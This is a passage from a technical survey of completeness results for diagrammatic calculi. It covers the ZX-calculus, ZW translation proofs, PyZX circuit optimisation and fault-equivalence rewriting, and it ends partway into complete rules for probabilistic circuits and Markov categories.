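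The CNOT gate flips its second qubit if the first is 1. As a ZX-diagram, it consists of a Z-spider that copies the first qubit and an X-spider that adds the copy to the second. Two CNOT gates in a row do nothing, and the rules prove it in three steps:

```
──Z──Z──         ──Z──         ──Z──         ─────
  │  │      =      ║      =             =
──X──X──         ──X──         ──X──         ─────

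         fusion     complementarity    identity
```

First, the two Z-spiders fuse, and so do the two X-spiders, leaving one Z-spider and one X-spider joined by two wires. Complementarity then removes both wires. Each remaining spider has phase 0 and two legs, so it is a plain wire. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices gives the same answer, but the rewriting also works inside a circuit with a hundred qubits, whose matrix is too large to write down.

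### Complete fragments by normal form

Coecke and Duncan's original calculus had all of these rules and treated H as a separate generator. H equals the quarter turns Z(π/2), X(π/2) and Z(π/2) applied in sequence. In 2009 Duncan and Simon Perdrix proved that this equation does not follow from the original rules, and it became an additional rule.

Nobody knew how many other rules were missing. *Completeness of the ZX-Calculus* (Jeandel, Perdrix and Vilmart, 2020) mentions the further difficulty that a phase can be any real number, so there are uncountably many generators. Researchers therefore restricted the phases. Allowing only multiples of π/2 gives the stabilizer, or Clifford, fragment, which is important for quantum error correction, but an ordinary computer can simulate all of its circuits efficiently. Allowing only multiples of π/4 gives the Clifford+T fragment, which can approximate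 any quantum computation as closely as desired.

Miriam Backens proved in 2013 that the rules are complete for the stabilizer fragment. The doctoral thesis *Completeness and the zx-calculus* (Backens, 2015) describes the proof. It first bends every input round into an output, which is reversible, so only states need to be compared. The rules then bring each state into a standard shape, with one Z-spider for every output, wires with an H on them between some pairs of spiders, and a single-qubit stabilizer operation on every output. To show that every diagram reaches this shape, the proof adds the pieces of the diagram one at a time and restores the shape after each.

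Unlike in the Boolean normal form, two different diagrams of this shape can denote the same state. For example, suppose three spiders a, b and c form a row, with one wire from a to b and another from b to c. Local complementation at a spider connects each pair of its neighbours that has no wire between them and disconnects each pair that does. At b, it connects a to c and turns the row into a triangle. With suitable single-qubit operations on the outputs, the row and the triangle denote the same state. Backens therefore narrowed the standard shape further and showed that the rules can derive every true equation between two diagrams of the narrower shape. Completeness then follows by the same argument as in the Boolean case, with one more derivation between the two diagrams in standard shape.

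In 2014 Backens proved completeness for Clifford+T diagrams on a single qubit, this time with a unique normal form. Such diagrams can approximate any operation on one qubit, but they cannot contain a CNOT gate. When the thesis appeared, work was under way to combine the two results into a completeness proof for Clifford+T diagrams on many qubits, but the eventual proof took a different route.

### A second interpretation that reveals a missing rule

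Also in 2014, Schröder de Witt and Zamdzhiev proved in *The ZX-calculus is incomplete for quantum mechanics* that rules were still missing. They used the general method of finding a second interpretation that gives both sides of every rule the same meaning. Every rewrite step then preserves a diagram's meaning under this interpretation too, so the rules cannot derive an equation that is false under it, even if the equation is true under the intended interpretation. Coecke and colleagues use the same method to show that De Morgan's law does not follow from the distributive law, by reinterpreting Boolean circuits so that the distributive law holds but De Morgan's law fails.

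Schröder de Witt and Zamdzhiev's second interpretation multiplies every phase by −3 and leaves everything else as it was. To see that the rules survive, one goes through them:

- Fusion still holds, because −3α − 3β = −3(α + β).
- Rules in which all phases are 0 do not change.
- In π-commutation, π becomes −3π, which is the same angle as π after two full turns. The phases α and −α become −3α and 3α, which are still opposite.
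- In the equation for H, π/2 becomes −3π/2, which is again the same angle as π/2.

Now one needs a true equation that breaks. Every operation on one qubit that can be undone is a rotation, and one can carry it out in the order X, Z, X or in the order Z, X, Z, with different angles. The formulas that convert between these angles are trigonometric, and multiplication by −3 does not respect them. Schröder de Witt and Zamdzhiev gave one such pair of diagrams and noted that others would work too. Here is a pair that is easy to check, with angles in degrees, rounded on the right:

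X(120) ; Z(120) ; X(120) = Z(106.1) ; X(51.3) ; Z(106.1)

Under the second interpretation, each 120 on the left becomes −360, a full turn, so the left side is a plain wire. The middle spider on the right becomes X(−154), whose matrix has non-zero entries off the diagonal. The two outer spiders are Z-spiders with one input and one output, so their matrices are diagonal and cannot cancel those entries. The right side is therefore not a plain wire, and the rules cannot derive the equation.

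This is consistent with Backens's stabilizer theorem, because multiplying a multiple of π/2 by −3 gives the same angle, so the two interpretations agree on all stabilizer diagrams.

Based on the counterexample, Schröder de Witt and Zamdzhiev proposed adding a "color-swap" rule that would turn an X, Z, X sequence into a Z, X, Z sequence. They did not have formulas for the angles, and suspected that even this rule might not be enough. Jeandel and colleagues later observed that the incompleteness argument can be adapted to any set of rules that combines angles only linearly, by adding them, taking whole-number multiples and adding constants. If the constants are multiples of π/4, for example, multiplying every phase by 9 leaves these constants unchanged. A complete set of rules for the whole calculus must therefore include a non-linear one.

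A second interpretation reveals one gap in the rules at a time, without showing whether any others remain. In the following years, researchers found two more true equations, both within the Clifford+T fragment, that the rules could not prove. They added both as rules, but completeness for that fragment remained an open question.

### A calculus that can add

Three qubits can be entangled in two essentially different ways. The standard examples are the GHZ state, |000⟩ + |111⟩, and the W state, |100⟩ + |010⟩ + |001⟩. The GHZ state is a Z-spider with three outputs. Every state has a ZX-diagram, but the W state's is complicated. In 2010 Coecke and Kissinger proposed a calculus with a separate generator for the W state, which developed into the ZW-calculus. A W-spider has a matrix entry of 1 wherever exactly one leg carries a 1, and 0 everywhere else.

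This generator makes arithmetic easier. The state |0⟩ + r|1⟩ can represent a number r. A Z-spider with phase 0, two inputs and one output turns the states for r and s into |0⟩ + rs|1⟩, so it multiplies the numbers. A W-spider with two inputs and one output, followed by a NOT gate, turns them into |0⟩ + (r + s)|1⟩, so it adds the numbers. In the ZX-calculus, fusion multiplies numbers of the form e^(iα) by adding their angles, but the calculus has no simple way to add the numbers, because their sum has a new length and a new angle that take trigonometry to calculate.

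In early 2015, Amar Hadzihasanovic proved a set of rules complete for ZW-diagrams that denote matrices of integers. His proof rewrites every diagram into a normal form. The entries of a composite matrix are sums of products, which probably helps explain why a general normal form was easier to find here than in the ZX-calculus. *Two complete axiomatisations of pure-state qubit quantum computing* (2018), by Hadzihasanovic, Ng and Wang, extends the result to matrices with entries from any commutative ring, meaning any number system with the usual laws of addition and multiplication, including the complex numbers. That proof also uses a normal form.

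### Proof by translation

Once one calculus has a complete set of rules, another can borrow it. Let F be a translation from ZX-diagrams to ZW-diagrams and G a translation back. Each replaces generators one by one and keeps the wiring. A proof by translation then involves four checks:

1. F preserves meaning, so ⟦F(D)⟧ = ⟦D⟧ for every ZX-generator D.
2. G preserves meaning in the same way.
3. The ZX-rules derive G(F(D)) = D for every ZX-generator D.
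4. For every ZW-rule l = r, the ZX-rules derive G(l) = G(r).

Suppose that two ZX-diagrams C and D have the same matrix. By the first check, F(C) and F(D) also have the same matrix, and because the ZW-rules are complete, they derive F(C) = F(D). By the fourth check, G turns every step of this derivation into a ZX-derivation. The third check connects its two ends to the original diagrams:

C = G(F(C)) = G(F(D)) = D

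The second check is not needed for this chain, but it matters when the fourth check fails. One can then add the equation G(l) = G(r) to the ZX-calculus as a new rule, which is sound because G preserves meaning. Translation is therefore also a way to complete a set of rules. If an equation fails the third check, one can add it as a rule too, provided that both translations preserve meaning.

A small Boolean example shows the checks at work. Suppose that we have complete rules for AND and NOT and want some for the NAND gate, x ↑ y = ¬(x ∧ y). F turns x ↑ y into ¬(x ∧ y). G turns ¬x into x ↑ x, and x ∧ y into (x ↑ y) ↑ (x ↑ y). The rule a ∧ b = b ∧ a becomes

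(a ↑ b) ↑ (a ↑ b) = (b ↑ a) ↑ (b ↑ a)

One could adopt this as a rule, but it is better to adopt a ↑ b = b ↑ a, which implies it. The round trip turns x ↑ y into an expression with four copies of x ↑ y. Simplifying that to x ↑ y requires the rule (z ↑ z) ↑ (z ↑ z) = z, which is double negation written with NAND.

In June 2017, Ng and Wang used this method in *A universal completion of the ZX-calculus* to prove completeness for the whole ZX-calculus. They took Hadzihasanovic's ZW-rules for complex matrices as the known calculus. The two checks on meaning take a line each. The round trip takes about a page, since the two calculi share six generators and only four need work. The remaining check, that the ZX-rules can derive every translated ZW-rule, fills the appendix.

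Ng and Wang also introduced two new boxes: a "triangle" with the matrix rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and a box that multiplies |1⟩ by a number λ ≥ 0. Both are abbreviations for diagrams made of ordinary spiders, so they do not extend what the calculus can express, but they make it easier to translate the W-spider and complex numbers of any size. One of the new rules adds two complex numbers, λ₁e^(iβ) + λ₂e^(iα) = λe^(iγ), where λ and γ depend non-linearly on the other four numbers, as the 2014 argument requires.

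### When the two calculi use different numbers

One month earlier, in May 2017, Jeandel, Perdrix and Vilmart had used translation to prove completeness for the Clifford+T fragment. Their task was harder in one respect, because the ZW-calculus available to them could express only integers. Clifford+T diagrams have entries of the form

a + bω + cω² + dω³, where ω = e^(iπ/4)

and a, b, c and d are fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. Jeandel and colleagues dealt with the fractions by adding one generator for the number ½ and one rule for it, and showed that the ZW-calculus stayed complete.

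That left ω, which can be replaced with a 4 × 4 matrix whose entries are only 0, 1 and −1. This works because ω⁴ = −1, so multiplying an entry by ω changes its four coefficients from (a, b, c, d) to (−d, a, b, c). Two additional wires are enough to carry the four coefficients, so F(D) is a diagram with two more inputs and two more outputs than D, and it denotes an encoded version of D's matrix. Diagrams side by side must share one pair of additional wires, since encoding them separately would give the wrong product.

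F now encodes meaning instead of preserving it, and the encoding must keep different matrices different. The round trip must recover D after we decode the result by plugging a fixed input and a fixed output into the additional wires. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

Jeandel and colleagues considered using a version of the ZW-calculus with ω built in, which would have made F simpler. They decided against it because the hard part was deriving the translated ZW-rules, and the version for integers had the simplest rules. They then put much of their effort into reducing the translated equations to two new axioms. Ng and Wang reused a large part of this work. For many of the ZW-rules in their appendix, they cite the derivation in Jeandel and colleagues' paper from the previous month.

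### From a long list of rules to a short one

The first complete rule sets were unwieldy, because a translated ZW-rule can contain many spiders. In January 2018 Jeandel and colleagues published a complete set for the whole calculus with one more rule than their Clifford+T set. They first proved that the Clifford+T rules can derive any equation between diagrams whose phases are linear in some variables, such as 2α + π/4, if the equation holds for all values of those variables. The proof moves each variable out of the diagram into one-legged spiders, which leaves a diagram with constant phases and some new inputs. The abstract Do-query for causal models similarly replaces a value with an open wire. Most of the translated ZW-rules had linear phases, and the others led to a single non-linear axiom.

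Wang's doctoral thesis, *Completeness of the ZX-calculus* (2018), shortened the earlier list of rules by simplifying the addition rule and showing that several rules for the triangle follow from the rest. It also supplies the formulas for the colour-swap rule that Schröder de Witt and Zamdzhiev had lacked. Van de Wetering describes a later set of rules that covers the whole calculus with one rule beyond the common core.

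For restricted problems, a smaller set of rules can be enough. Wang proved that nine rules are complete for Clifford+T circuits on two qubits by deriving each of 17 equations that others had already proved complete for such circuits. This is again a proof by translation, with ordinary circuits as the known calculus. Jeandel and colleagues point out that some of the derivations have to pass through diagrams outside the fragment, with angles that are not even rational multiples of π. A complete set of rules for a fragment therefore may not stay inside it. Researchers also still use the oldest complete fragment, stabilizer diagrams, on its own. *Quantum Information Flow under String-Diagram Rewriting* (2026), for example, uses only the rules that are complete for that fragment.

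### Where the time went

| Date | Step | Time taken | What held it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Duncan and Perdrix show that the equation for H is missing | 1 year after the calculus | Nobody had a proof that the rules could not derive it |
| 2013 | Backens proves completeness for stabilizer diagrams | 5 years after the calculus | The missing equation, and the lack of a normal form that the rules could reach |
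| 2014 | Backens covers Clifford+T on one qubit; Schröder de Witt and Zamdzhiev show that the full calculus is incomplete | 1 year after the stabilizer result | The stabilizer normal form does not extend to other angles |
| 2015 | Hadzihasanovic completes the ZW-calculus for integers | 5 years after Coecke and Kissinger's proposal | It needed further generators, rules and a normal form |
| May 2017 | Jeandel and colleagues cover all of Clifford+T | 2 years after the ZW result | The encoding of ω, and deriving the translated rules |
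| June 2017 | Ng and Wang cover all maps between qubits | 1 month after Clifford+T | The ZW-calculus for complex numbers was in a thesis not yet online |
| January 2018 | Jeandel and colleagues need only one non-linear axiom | 7 months after the first full result | Shrinking the translated rules |

The entries in the last column are partly a matter of judgement, but the dates show that progress was slow while researchers tried to extend the ZX-rules by working only inside the ZX-calculus. The full theorem followed quickly once there was a complete calculus that covered the numbers it needed.

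### Starting a new calculus

Someone who builds a calculus today can take the same steps in a better order, starting with the interpretation and deciding which differences between diagrams count. Backens's first stabilizer theorem held only up to constant factors, and extending it to exact equality required another normal form for those factors. In a calculus for explanations of neural networks, a comparable decision is whether an explanation must hold when someone sets a ReLU unit to −1, a value the unit never produces.

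The next step is to find a fragment for which completeness is feasible to prove. It helps if someone has already classified the objects that the fragment describes. Backens built on physicists' existing work on graph states and local complementation, and had to show that the ZX-rules could reproduce it. Such a fragment may be too weak for the intended applications, as the stabilizer fragment is for general quantum computing, but a completeness proof shows that the core rules are adequate within the fragment.

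Outside the fragment, looking for a second interpretation is worthwhile before attempting a completeness proof. This means looking for a change to the parameters that keeps every rule valid but makes some true equation false. The search takes far less work than a completeness proof, and the equation that fails may point to the missing rule. An unsuccessful search doesn't show that the rules are complete.

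The next step is to find a complete calculus to translate into. This was easier for the ZX-calculus than it may be for a new calculus, because the candidates were few and closely related. Van de Wetering cites a classification by Carette and Jeandel in which, apart from trivial variations, only three kinds of spider on qubits can interact with Z-spiders through a bialgebra rule. For ReLU networks, Zhang and Bölcskei chose Łukasiewicz logic, which has truth values between 0 and 1. If no suitable calculus exists, researchers have to build one, choosing generators that make a normal form easy to find rather than ones that are convenient for users. They still have to find a normal form when they use translation, since the proof for the ZW-calculus depends on one, but they can do that work in whichever calculus makes it easiest.

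## What completeness gave users of the ZX-calculus

Jeandel and colleagues regarded the lack of complete rules for a universal fragment as the main obstacle to wider use of the ZX-calculus. But the best-known software built since then uses the older core rules, which are complete only for Clifford diagrams. A program that simplifies circuits needs sound rules, not complete ones, because a sound rewrite gives a correct circuit even if other rules are missing. Completeness matters when someone needs a guarantee that the rules can derive every true equation between diagrams in the fragment.

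People also used the calculus before 2017. Jeandel and colleagues list applications to quantum error-correcting codes, the foundations of physics and measurement-based quantum computing, which computes by measuring the qubits of an entangled state one after another. Most of the work they cite appeared between 2010 and 2016, when no universal fragment had complete rules. They also mention Quantomatic, an interactive theorem prover for diagrams that dates back to at least 2011. VyZX is a more recent library for the proof assistant Coq. Its developers used Coq to prove that the ZX-rules are sound, meaning that they preserve the matrix a diagram represents, and soundness is enough to trust a finished derivation.

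### Fewer T gates

On an error-corrected quantum computer, a T gate, which is Z(π/4), typically takes at least ten times the resources of a Clifford gate. Engineers therefore try to reduce a circuit's T-count, the number of T gates in it. Two papers from early 2019 showed how to do this with ZX-diagrams. Duncan, Kissinger and colleagues developed the basic method in *Graph-theoretic Simplification of Quantum Circuits with the ZX-calculus*. Kissinger and van de Wetering extended it to T gates in *Reducing T-count with the ZX-calculus* and implemented it in PyZX, an open-source Python library.

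The method first turns every spider of the circuit's diagram into a Z-spider, with an H on each connecting wire. It then removes spiders that have phase π/2 or −π/2 and touch no input or output, by applying local complementation to their neighbours and adjusting the neighbours' phases. A related rule removes connected pairs of spiders with phases 0 or π. Each step removes at least one spider, so the procedure always stops. A Clifford circuit ends up in the kind of standard shape that Backens used in her completeness proof, with a size at most quadratic in the number of qubits. For this method, the technique of Backens's proof was arguably more useful than the theorem.

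T gates obstruct this procedure, because no rule deletes a spider with phase π/4. Kissinger and van de Wetering split such a spider in two and move its angle onto a side branch, called a phase gadget. When two gadgets attach to the same set of spiders, they merge and their angles add. Two angles of π/4 add up to π/2, a Clifford phase, so two T gates disappear even if they were far apart in the circuit.

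The simplified diagram no longer looks like a circuit, but Kissinger and van de Wetering found that they did not have to turn it back into one. In their method, called phase teleportation, they name each T gate's angle α₁, α₂ and so on, and track which angles merge during simplification. Suppose α₁ and α₇ merge into α₁ + α₇. The original circuit would simplify to the same diagram if its first angle were α₁ + α₇ and its seventh were 0, so they can make that change in the original circuit and leave every other gate alone.

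In tests on 36 standard circuits, PyZX matched the best published T-count for circuits without extra qubits on 20, beat it on 6 and fell short on 10. Most runs took a few seconds on a laptop. The last column of the table adds TODD, an existing optimiser that uses a different algebraic method.

| Circuit | T gates at the start | Best earlier result | PyZX | PyZX, then TODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mod5₄ | 28 | 16 | 8 | 7 |
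| adder₈ | 399 | 213 | 173 | 167 |
| nth-prime₆ | 567 | 400 | 279 | 279 |
| Adder64 | 2618 | 504 | 504 | 504 |
| gf(2⁸)-mult | 448 | 216 | 264 | 214 |

PyZX did best on circuits with many H gates, which interrupt the older methods. PyZX combined with TODD matched or beat every other method on all 36 circuits.

Complete rules for the whole calculus had existed for over a year by then. Kissinger and van de Wetering cite them but use only the rules that are complete for Clifford diagrams, even though every benchmark circuit contains T gates. The ZX-calculus was not essential either. Within days of the first version of Kissinger and van de Wetering's paper, Zhang and Chen reported nearly identical T-counts from an independent method that used rotations instead of ZX-diagrams.

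### A check that can only say yes

The same simplifier can test whether two circuits are equal. It simplifies a diagram of the first circuit followed by the second in reverse with every gate inverted. If only bare wires remain, the circuits are equal, and the list of rewrites proves it. Kissinger and van de Wetering confirmed all their optimised circuits this way, as well as all but one of the circuits from an earlier optimiser. A separate tool then showed that the remaining circuit was wrong.

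The failed run was a useful hint in that case, but not a proof. Peham, Burgholzer and Wille (2022), in *Equivalence Checking of Quantum Circuits with the ZX-Calculus*, proved that the procedure always succeeds on equal Clifford circuits. They also gave a simple pair of equal non-Clifford circuits on which it gets stuck. Circuits with auxiliary qubits, which start in a fixed state and serve as working memory, are especially difficult. Their faster C++ implementation performed about as well as a method based on decision diagrams in many cases, but each method was clearly better on some types of circuit, so they recommend using both. They also had to allow for rounding, because a computer stores most angles only approximately, so two angles that should cancel may leave a tiny remainder.

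*Equivalence checking of quantum circuits via intermediary matrix product operator* (2024) names incompleteness as the major drawback of this approach. The ZX-calculus had had complete rules for about seven years by then, so it is the procedure that is incomplete. Adding the missing rules might not fix this, because a rule such as colour-swap never makes a diagram smaller, so nothing would lead the simplifier to apply it.

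### Rewriting that preserves fault tolerance

Work on error correction has produced a stricter notion of equality, called fault equivalence, with its own completeness theorem. Two circuits can have the same matrix but react very differently to noise. In *Fault Tolerance by Construction*, Rodatz, Poór and Kissinger (2025) therefore restrict the ZX-rules to those that preserve fault equivalence. Two diagrams are fault-equivalent if every undetectable fault in one has a counterpart in the other with the same effect and no greater weight, where a fault's weight is the number of elementary errors needed to cause it.

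Ordinary fusion shows why the restriction is necessary. By fusion, these three diagrams denote the same matrix:

```
 \   /          \         /          \        /
   Z             Z ───── Z            Z ──── Z
 /   \          /         \           │      │
                                      Z ──── Z
                                     /        \
```

Suppose that a bit flip (a stray NOT gate) can occur on any wire. In the middle diagram, where the spider has been split, one flip on the connecting wire has the same effect as flips on both left-hand legs. In the first diagram, causing that effect takes two flips. The ring on the right avoids this problem. Its four spiders force all the ring's wires to carry the same bit, so a single flip on the ring produces a contradiction, which shows up as an unexpected measurement outcome. Two flips on the ring go undetected, but they do no more damage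 than two flips on the legs.

Rüsch, Kissinger and Rodatz use this four-legged spider as their running example in *Completeness for Fault Equivalence of Clifford ZX Diagrams* (October 2025), which proves a set of rules complete for fault equivalence. Their proof attaches each possible fault to the diagram as a separate gadget and pushes the gadgets to the outer wires, leaving a noise-free diagram in the middle. For that diagram they use the Clifford completeness theorem from 2013, so their result, unlike PyZX, depends directly on an earlier completeness theorem. They had no complete calculus to translate the gadgets into, so they constructed a new normal form that lists each distinct undetectable fault once, with its lowest weight.

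The list can grow exponentially, as expected, because checking fault equivalence is NP-hard. Rüsch and colleagues turned the proof into a program that checks fault equivalence, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of qubits and error checks instead of the number of possible faults. Adding one rule makes the system complete for agreement on all faults below a chosen weight, and adding a different rule makes it complete for a one-way comparison, in which one diagram is at least as robust as the other. The case of diagrams with T gates remains open, and they expect it to be hard because a T gate can turn a simple flip into something that is no longer a flip.

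In *Automated reduction of fault-tolerant circuits*, Jeon, Lee and Kim (2026) automated the search for better circuits using four rewrite rules. Three rearrange the circuit, and the fourth removes one auxiliary qubit and one CNOT gate. On one round of error checks for the Steane code, which protects one qubit by spreading it over seven, the search cut the number of auxiliary qubits prepared from 30 to 18 and the number of CNOT gates from 54 to 42. In simulations with an error rate of 0.1% per two-qubit gate, the smaller circuit lowered the rate of uncorrected errors by about 21%. All four rules preserve fault tolerance, so nobody had to check it separately for each candidate. This guarantee comes from the rules' soundness, and these four rules were enough to find the smaller circuit.

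### Complete rules for ordinary quantum circuits

Quantum circuits are older and far more widely used than the ZX-calculus, but they had no complete set of rules until Clément, Heurtel and colleagues gave one in *A Complete Equational Theory for Quantum Circuits* (2022). They say the problem had been open for 30 years. Earlier theorems covered only restricted cases, such as circuits on at most two qubits.

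The result does not follow from ZX-completeness, even though every circuit is a ZX-diagram, because a ZX-derivation between two circuits may pass through diagrams that are not circuits. For example, the proof that two CNOT gates cancel fuses their spiders into one Z-spider and one X-spider joined by two wires, and no arrangement of gates has that shape. Translating a derivation back into circuits would require a circuit for every intermediate diagram, but some intermediate diagrams denote operations that no circuit of reversible gates can perform.

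Clément and colleagues instead translated from the LOv-calculus, which describes optical circuits where a photon travels along one of several paths, and which had recently received a complete set of rules. All of its components are reversible, as quantum gates are, so translations exist in both directions. The difficult part is parallel composition, because adding a qubit doubles the number of basis states, while adding a path adds only one. Three qubits therefore correspond to eight paths, and a device that shifts the phase on a single path becomes a gate that acts on one of eight basis states, which involves all three qubits. Much of the proof derives the algebra of such multi-controlled gates from rules about small gates.

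So the ZX-calculus contributed a precedent for the method here, and its theorem played no part. Simon Perdrix worked on both proofs.

In their 2023 paper on minimal theories, Clément and colleagues reduced the rules to the short list described earlier. They also extended their proof that the standard gates need an infinite family of rules, showing that the same holds for every universal set of reversible gates of bounded size. They did this by running the translation argument in reverse. If another gate set had a complete theory with rules of bounded size, translating it would give one for the standard gates, which is impossible.

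Later work has built on these theorems. *A Complete Equational Theory for Quantum Circuits with Generalized Control* (2026) covers a larger language of controlled gates. Its proof takes completeness for a small core of gates from an existing theory of controlled circuits. It then uses the fact that the rules are complete for the larger language if they can rewrite every additional gate into a circuit of core gates. Adding a new box to a complete calculus therefore requires only a sound rule that defines it in terms of the old ones.

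Extending completeness to systems with more than two levels took new proofs. Wang's thesis extends the stabilizer completeness theorem to qutrits, which have three levels. This was not routine, partly because the group of single-system Clifford operations grows from 24 elements to 216. Rüsch and colleagues cite a 2022 completeness theorem by Booth and Carette for the stabilizer fragment in every odd prime dimension.

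### A derivation that nobody has written down

Completeness also narrows the reasons a derivation can fail. Before 2017, someone who couldn't derive an equation between ZX-diagrams had to consider that a rule might be missing, and several times one was. With a complete set of rules, either the equation is false or the search hasn't gone far enough.

Van de Wetering gives an example from the ZH-calculus, a complete relative of the ZX-calculus with a generator based on AND. The example builds a controlled H gate, which applies H to a target qubit only if a control qubit is 1. Up to a constant phase, H equals three 90° rotations in sequence, X(π/2), Z(π/2) and X(π/2). One circuit makes all three conditional on the control. Another makes only the middle one conditional, so it needs fewer controlled rotations. If the control is 0, the two outer rotations combine into a NOT gate, which an additional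 NOT on the target cancels. If the control is 1, a CNOT cancels the additional NOT. After a phase correction on the control, the two circuits are equal.

The rules must therefore be able to turn one circuit into the other, but van de Wetering knew of no intuitive derivation and expected any to be complicated. The more efficient circuit came from an observation about the middle turn and some trial and error. He reports that this approach often works.

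### Choosing rewrites and getting a circuit back

Completeness does not provide a strategy for choosing rewrites, so users have had to find one elsewhere. Even the simplification rules in PyZX give different diagrams depending on the order in which one applies them, although the final number of T-type phases is always the same. *Reducing 2-QuBit Gate Count for ZX-Calculus based Quantum Circuit Optimization* (2023) selects rewrites with heuristics and confirms each result with the equality check. *Reinforcement Learning Based Quantum Circuit Optimization via ZX-Calculus* (2023) uses machine learning to choose rewrites. Jeon and colleagues search over circuits instead of diagrams, because too many rewrites apply to a typical ZX-diagram.

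A simplified diagram is also of little use to an engineer who can't turn it back into gates. Duncan and colleagues note that nobody knows an efficient general method for doing this, even for diagrams that represent a valid quantum operation. Their simplification steps preserve a property of the graph called generalised flow, which ensures that they can extract a circuit piece by piece. Jeon and colleagues attempt extraction after every rewrite and discard the diagrams for which it fails.

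Extraction can also undo the gains. According to van de Wetering's doctoral thesis, *Quantum Theory from Principles, Quantum Software from Diagrams* (2021), the method is relatively slow and often increases the number of two-qubit gates. This increase is undesirable because two-qubit gates can be much more error-prone. On one IBM machine that Peham and colleagues cite, a CNOT failed about eleven times as often as a single-qubit NOT. Phase teleportation avoids the problem by never extracting a circuit, but it leaves the number of CNOT gates unchanged.

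## Complete rules for probabilistic circuits

In the diagram of a causal model, the boxes hold tables of probabilities instead of quantum gates. Some equations between these diagrams are true whatever the tables contain, and a short list of axioms about copying and discarding is enough to prove them. Equations that depend on the numbers in the tables need more rules, and a complete set of rules has existed since 2024 for tables whose inputs and outputs are bits. In principle, this set already covers a class of explanations of neural networks.

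### Copying and discarding random values

The general setting is a Markov category, a name that Tobias Fritz introduced in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels* (2019). Its standard example consists of finite sets and stochastic matrices. A box from X to Y lists, for every value x, the probabilities P(y | x) of the possible outputs, which add up to 1. Composing two boxes in sequence means summing over the values of the wire between them:

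P(z | x) = Σ P(z | y) P(y | x), with one term for each y

Every type of wire has a copying box and a discarding box. Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Markov Categories, Causal Theories, and the Do-Calculus*, list the axioms they obey:

```
copy ; (copy ⊗ id)    = copy ; (id ⊗ copy)   either copy can be the one to copy again
copy ; swap           = copy                 the two copies are interchangeable
copy ; (discard ⊗ id) = id                   copying and then discarding one copy does nothing
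f ; discard           = discard              discarding f's outputs amounts to discarding its inputs
```

Copying a pair of wires also means copying each wire separately, and the same goes for discarding.

The axioms for copying treat a random value as already having a definite outcome, so all its copies agree. Discarding an output means summing over its values, so the axiom about f means that P(y | x) sums to 1 for every x. Fritz and Liang (2022), in *Free gs-monoidal categories and free Markov categories*, trace the other axioms to 1990s work on graph rewriting that had nothing to do with probability. "gs" stands for garbage and sharing.

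The list leaves out the copying rule for Boolean gates, f ; copy = copy ; (f ⊗ f). For stochastic matrices, this rule holds exactly when f is deterministic.

### Equations that hold whatever the boxes contain

Suppose we have a collection of boxes and know only their names and the types of their wires. The free Markov category consists of all the diagrams we can build from them, with two diagrams equal only if the axioms imply it, which Yin and Zhang summarise as "no junk no noise".

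Fritz and Liang give a simple test for equality in this category. They represent a diagram as a graph in which a copied wire is a single wire with several ends, so the order of copying leaves no trace. A box is eliminable if nothing uses any of its outputs. One removes such a box, which may make another box eliminable, and continues until none is left:

```
a ──[ f ]──┬──[ g ]──[ k ]──●
           │                          =     a ──[ f ]── y
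           └── y
```

Here the procedure removes k first and then g. It always stops because each step removes a box, and the order of removal doesn't affect the result. Two diagrams are equal under the axioms if and only if they reduce to the same graph. Every remaining box leads to an output, so one can easily compare two graphs by starting at the outputs and following the wires backwards through both at once. *A Graphical Construction of Free Markov Categories* (Yin, 2022) proves a similar result by cutting pieces out of drawings and replacing them.

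The axioms are therefore complete in the sense that any equation that holds in every Markov category, for every choice of contents for the boxes, has a derivation. But *De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability* (2021) points out that many Markov categories have nothing to do with probability, so the axioms can't prove facts about particular tables. For example, tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.3 and negating the result is the same as tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.7, but the two diagrams have different boxes and no derivation connects them.

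In the toy network, nothing uses h once somebody sets y, so the axioms show that f becomes irrelevant to the output. They can't show that f computes AND. The do-calculus also works without knowing the tables, and it builds on this kind of reasoning about irrelevance.

### Gates and coins

Fritz's *A presentation of the category of stochastic matrices* (2009) gave complete rules for the tables themselves, and *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* (2024) restates the result in modern terms. In those diagrams, parallel wires stand for alternatives, so n input wires represent one variable with n possible values. But a causal diagram needs parallel wires that carry several variables at once.

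Piedeleu and colleagues found complete rules for diagrams of this second type in which every wire carries a bit. The diagrams combine Boolean gates with a coin for every probability p, which is a box with no inputs that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. These circuits can represent every table of probabilities from m bits to n bits, so the calculus is universal as well as complete.

Many of the rules use an if-then-else gate, which one can build from the ordinary gates:

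if(g, a, b) = (g ∧ a) ∨ (¬g ∧ b)

When g is a coin, the gate randomly selects a or b. Piedeleu and colleagues illustrate this with a game of three tosses. The first coin, x, comes up heads with probability 0.1. The second, y, comes up heads with probability 0.2 if x was heads and 0.3 if it was tails. The third comes up heads with probability 0.4 if y was heads and 0.5 if it was tails. The problem is to find the overall probability that the third toss comes up heads.

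The rules imply that a random choice between two coins is itself a coin:

if(coin r, coin p, coin q) = coin (rp + (1 − r)q)

Applying this twice reduces the whole circuit to a single coin:

```
if(coin 0.1,  coin 0.2, coin 0.3) = coin 0.29     0.1 · 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.29
if(coin 0.29, coin 0.4, coin 0.5) = coin 0.471    0.29 · 0.4 + 0.71 · 0.5 = 0.471
```

The answer is 0.471. The first step works because nothing else in the circuit uses x. If x were also an output, it would be correlated with the third toss, and a single coin could not reproduce that correlation.

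The rule set contains the Boolean axioms, the rules for copying and discarding, and four rules specific to coins:

| Rule | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Negation | NOT applied to coin p is coin 1 − p. |
| Regrouping | A choice among three options can take place in a different order, with adjusted probabilities. |
| Separate tosses | Two if-then-else gates can stop sharing a toss if the correlation between them is redundant, for instance because only one of their outputs ever counts. |
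| Exchange | One can draw two random bits in either order, with the second depending on the first. |

For example, regrouping turns "toss a fair coin between z and a fair choice of x or y" into "take x with probability ¼, otherwise take y with probability ⅓, and otherwise take z". Either way, x and y have probability ¼ each, and z has ½. The exchange rule expresses Bayes' law, P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), as a diagram. It also applies when both distributions depend on a further input.

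### A probability table as a normal form

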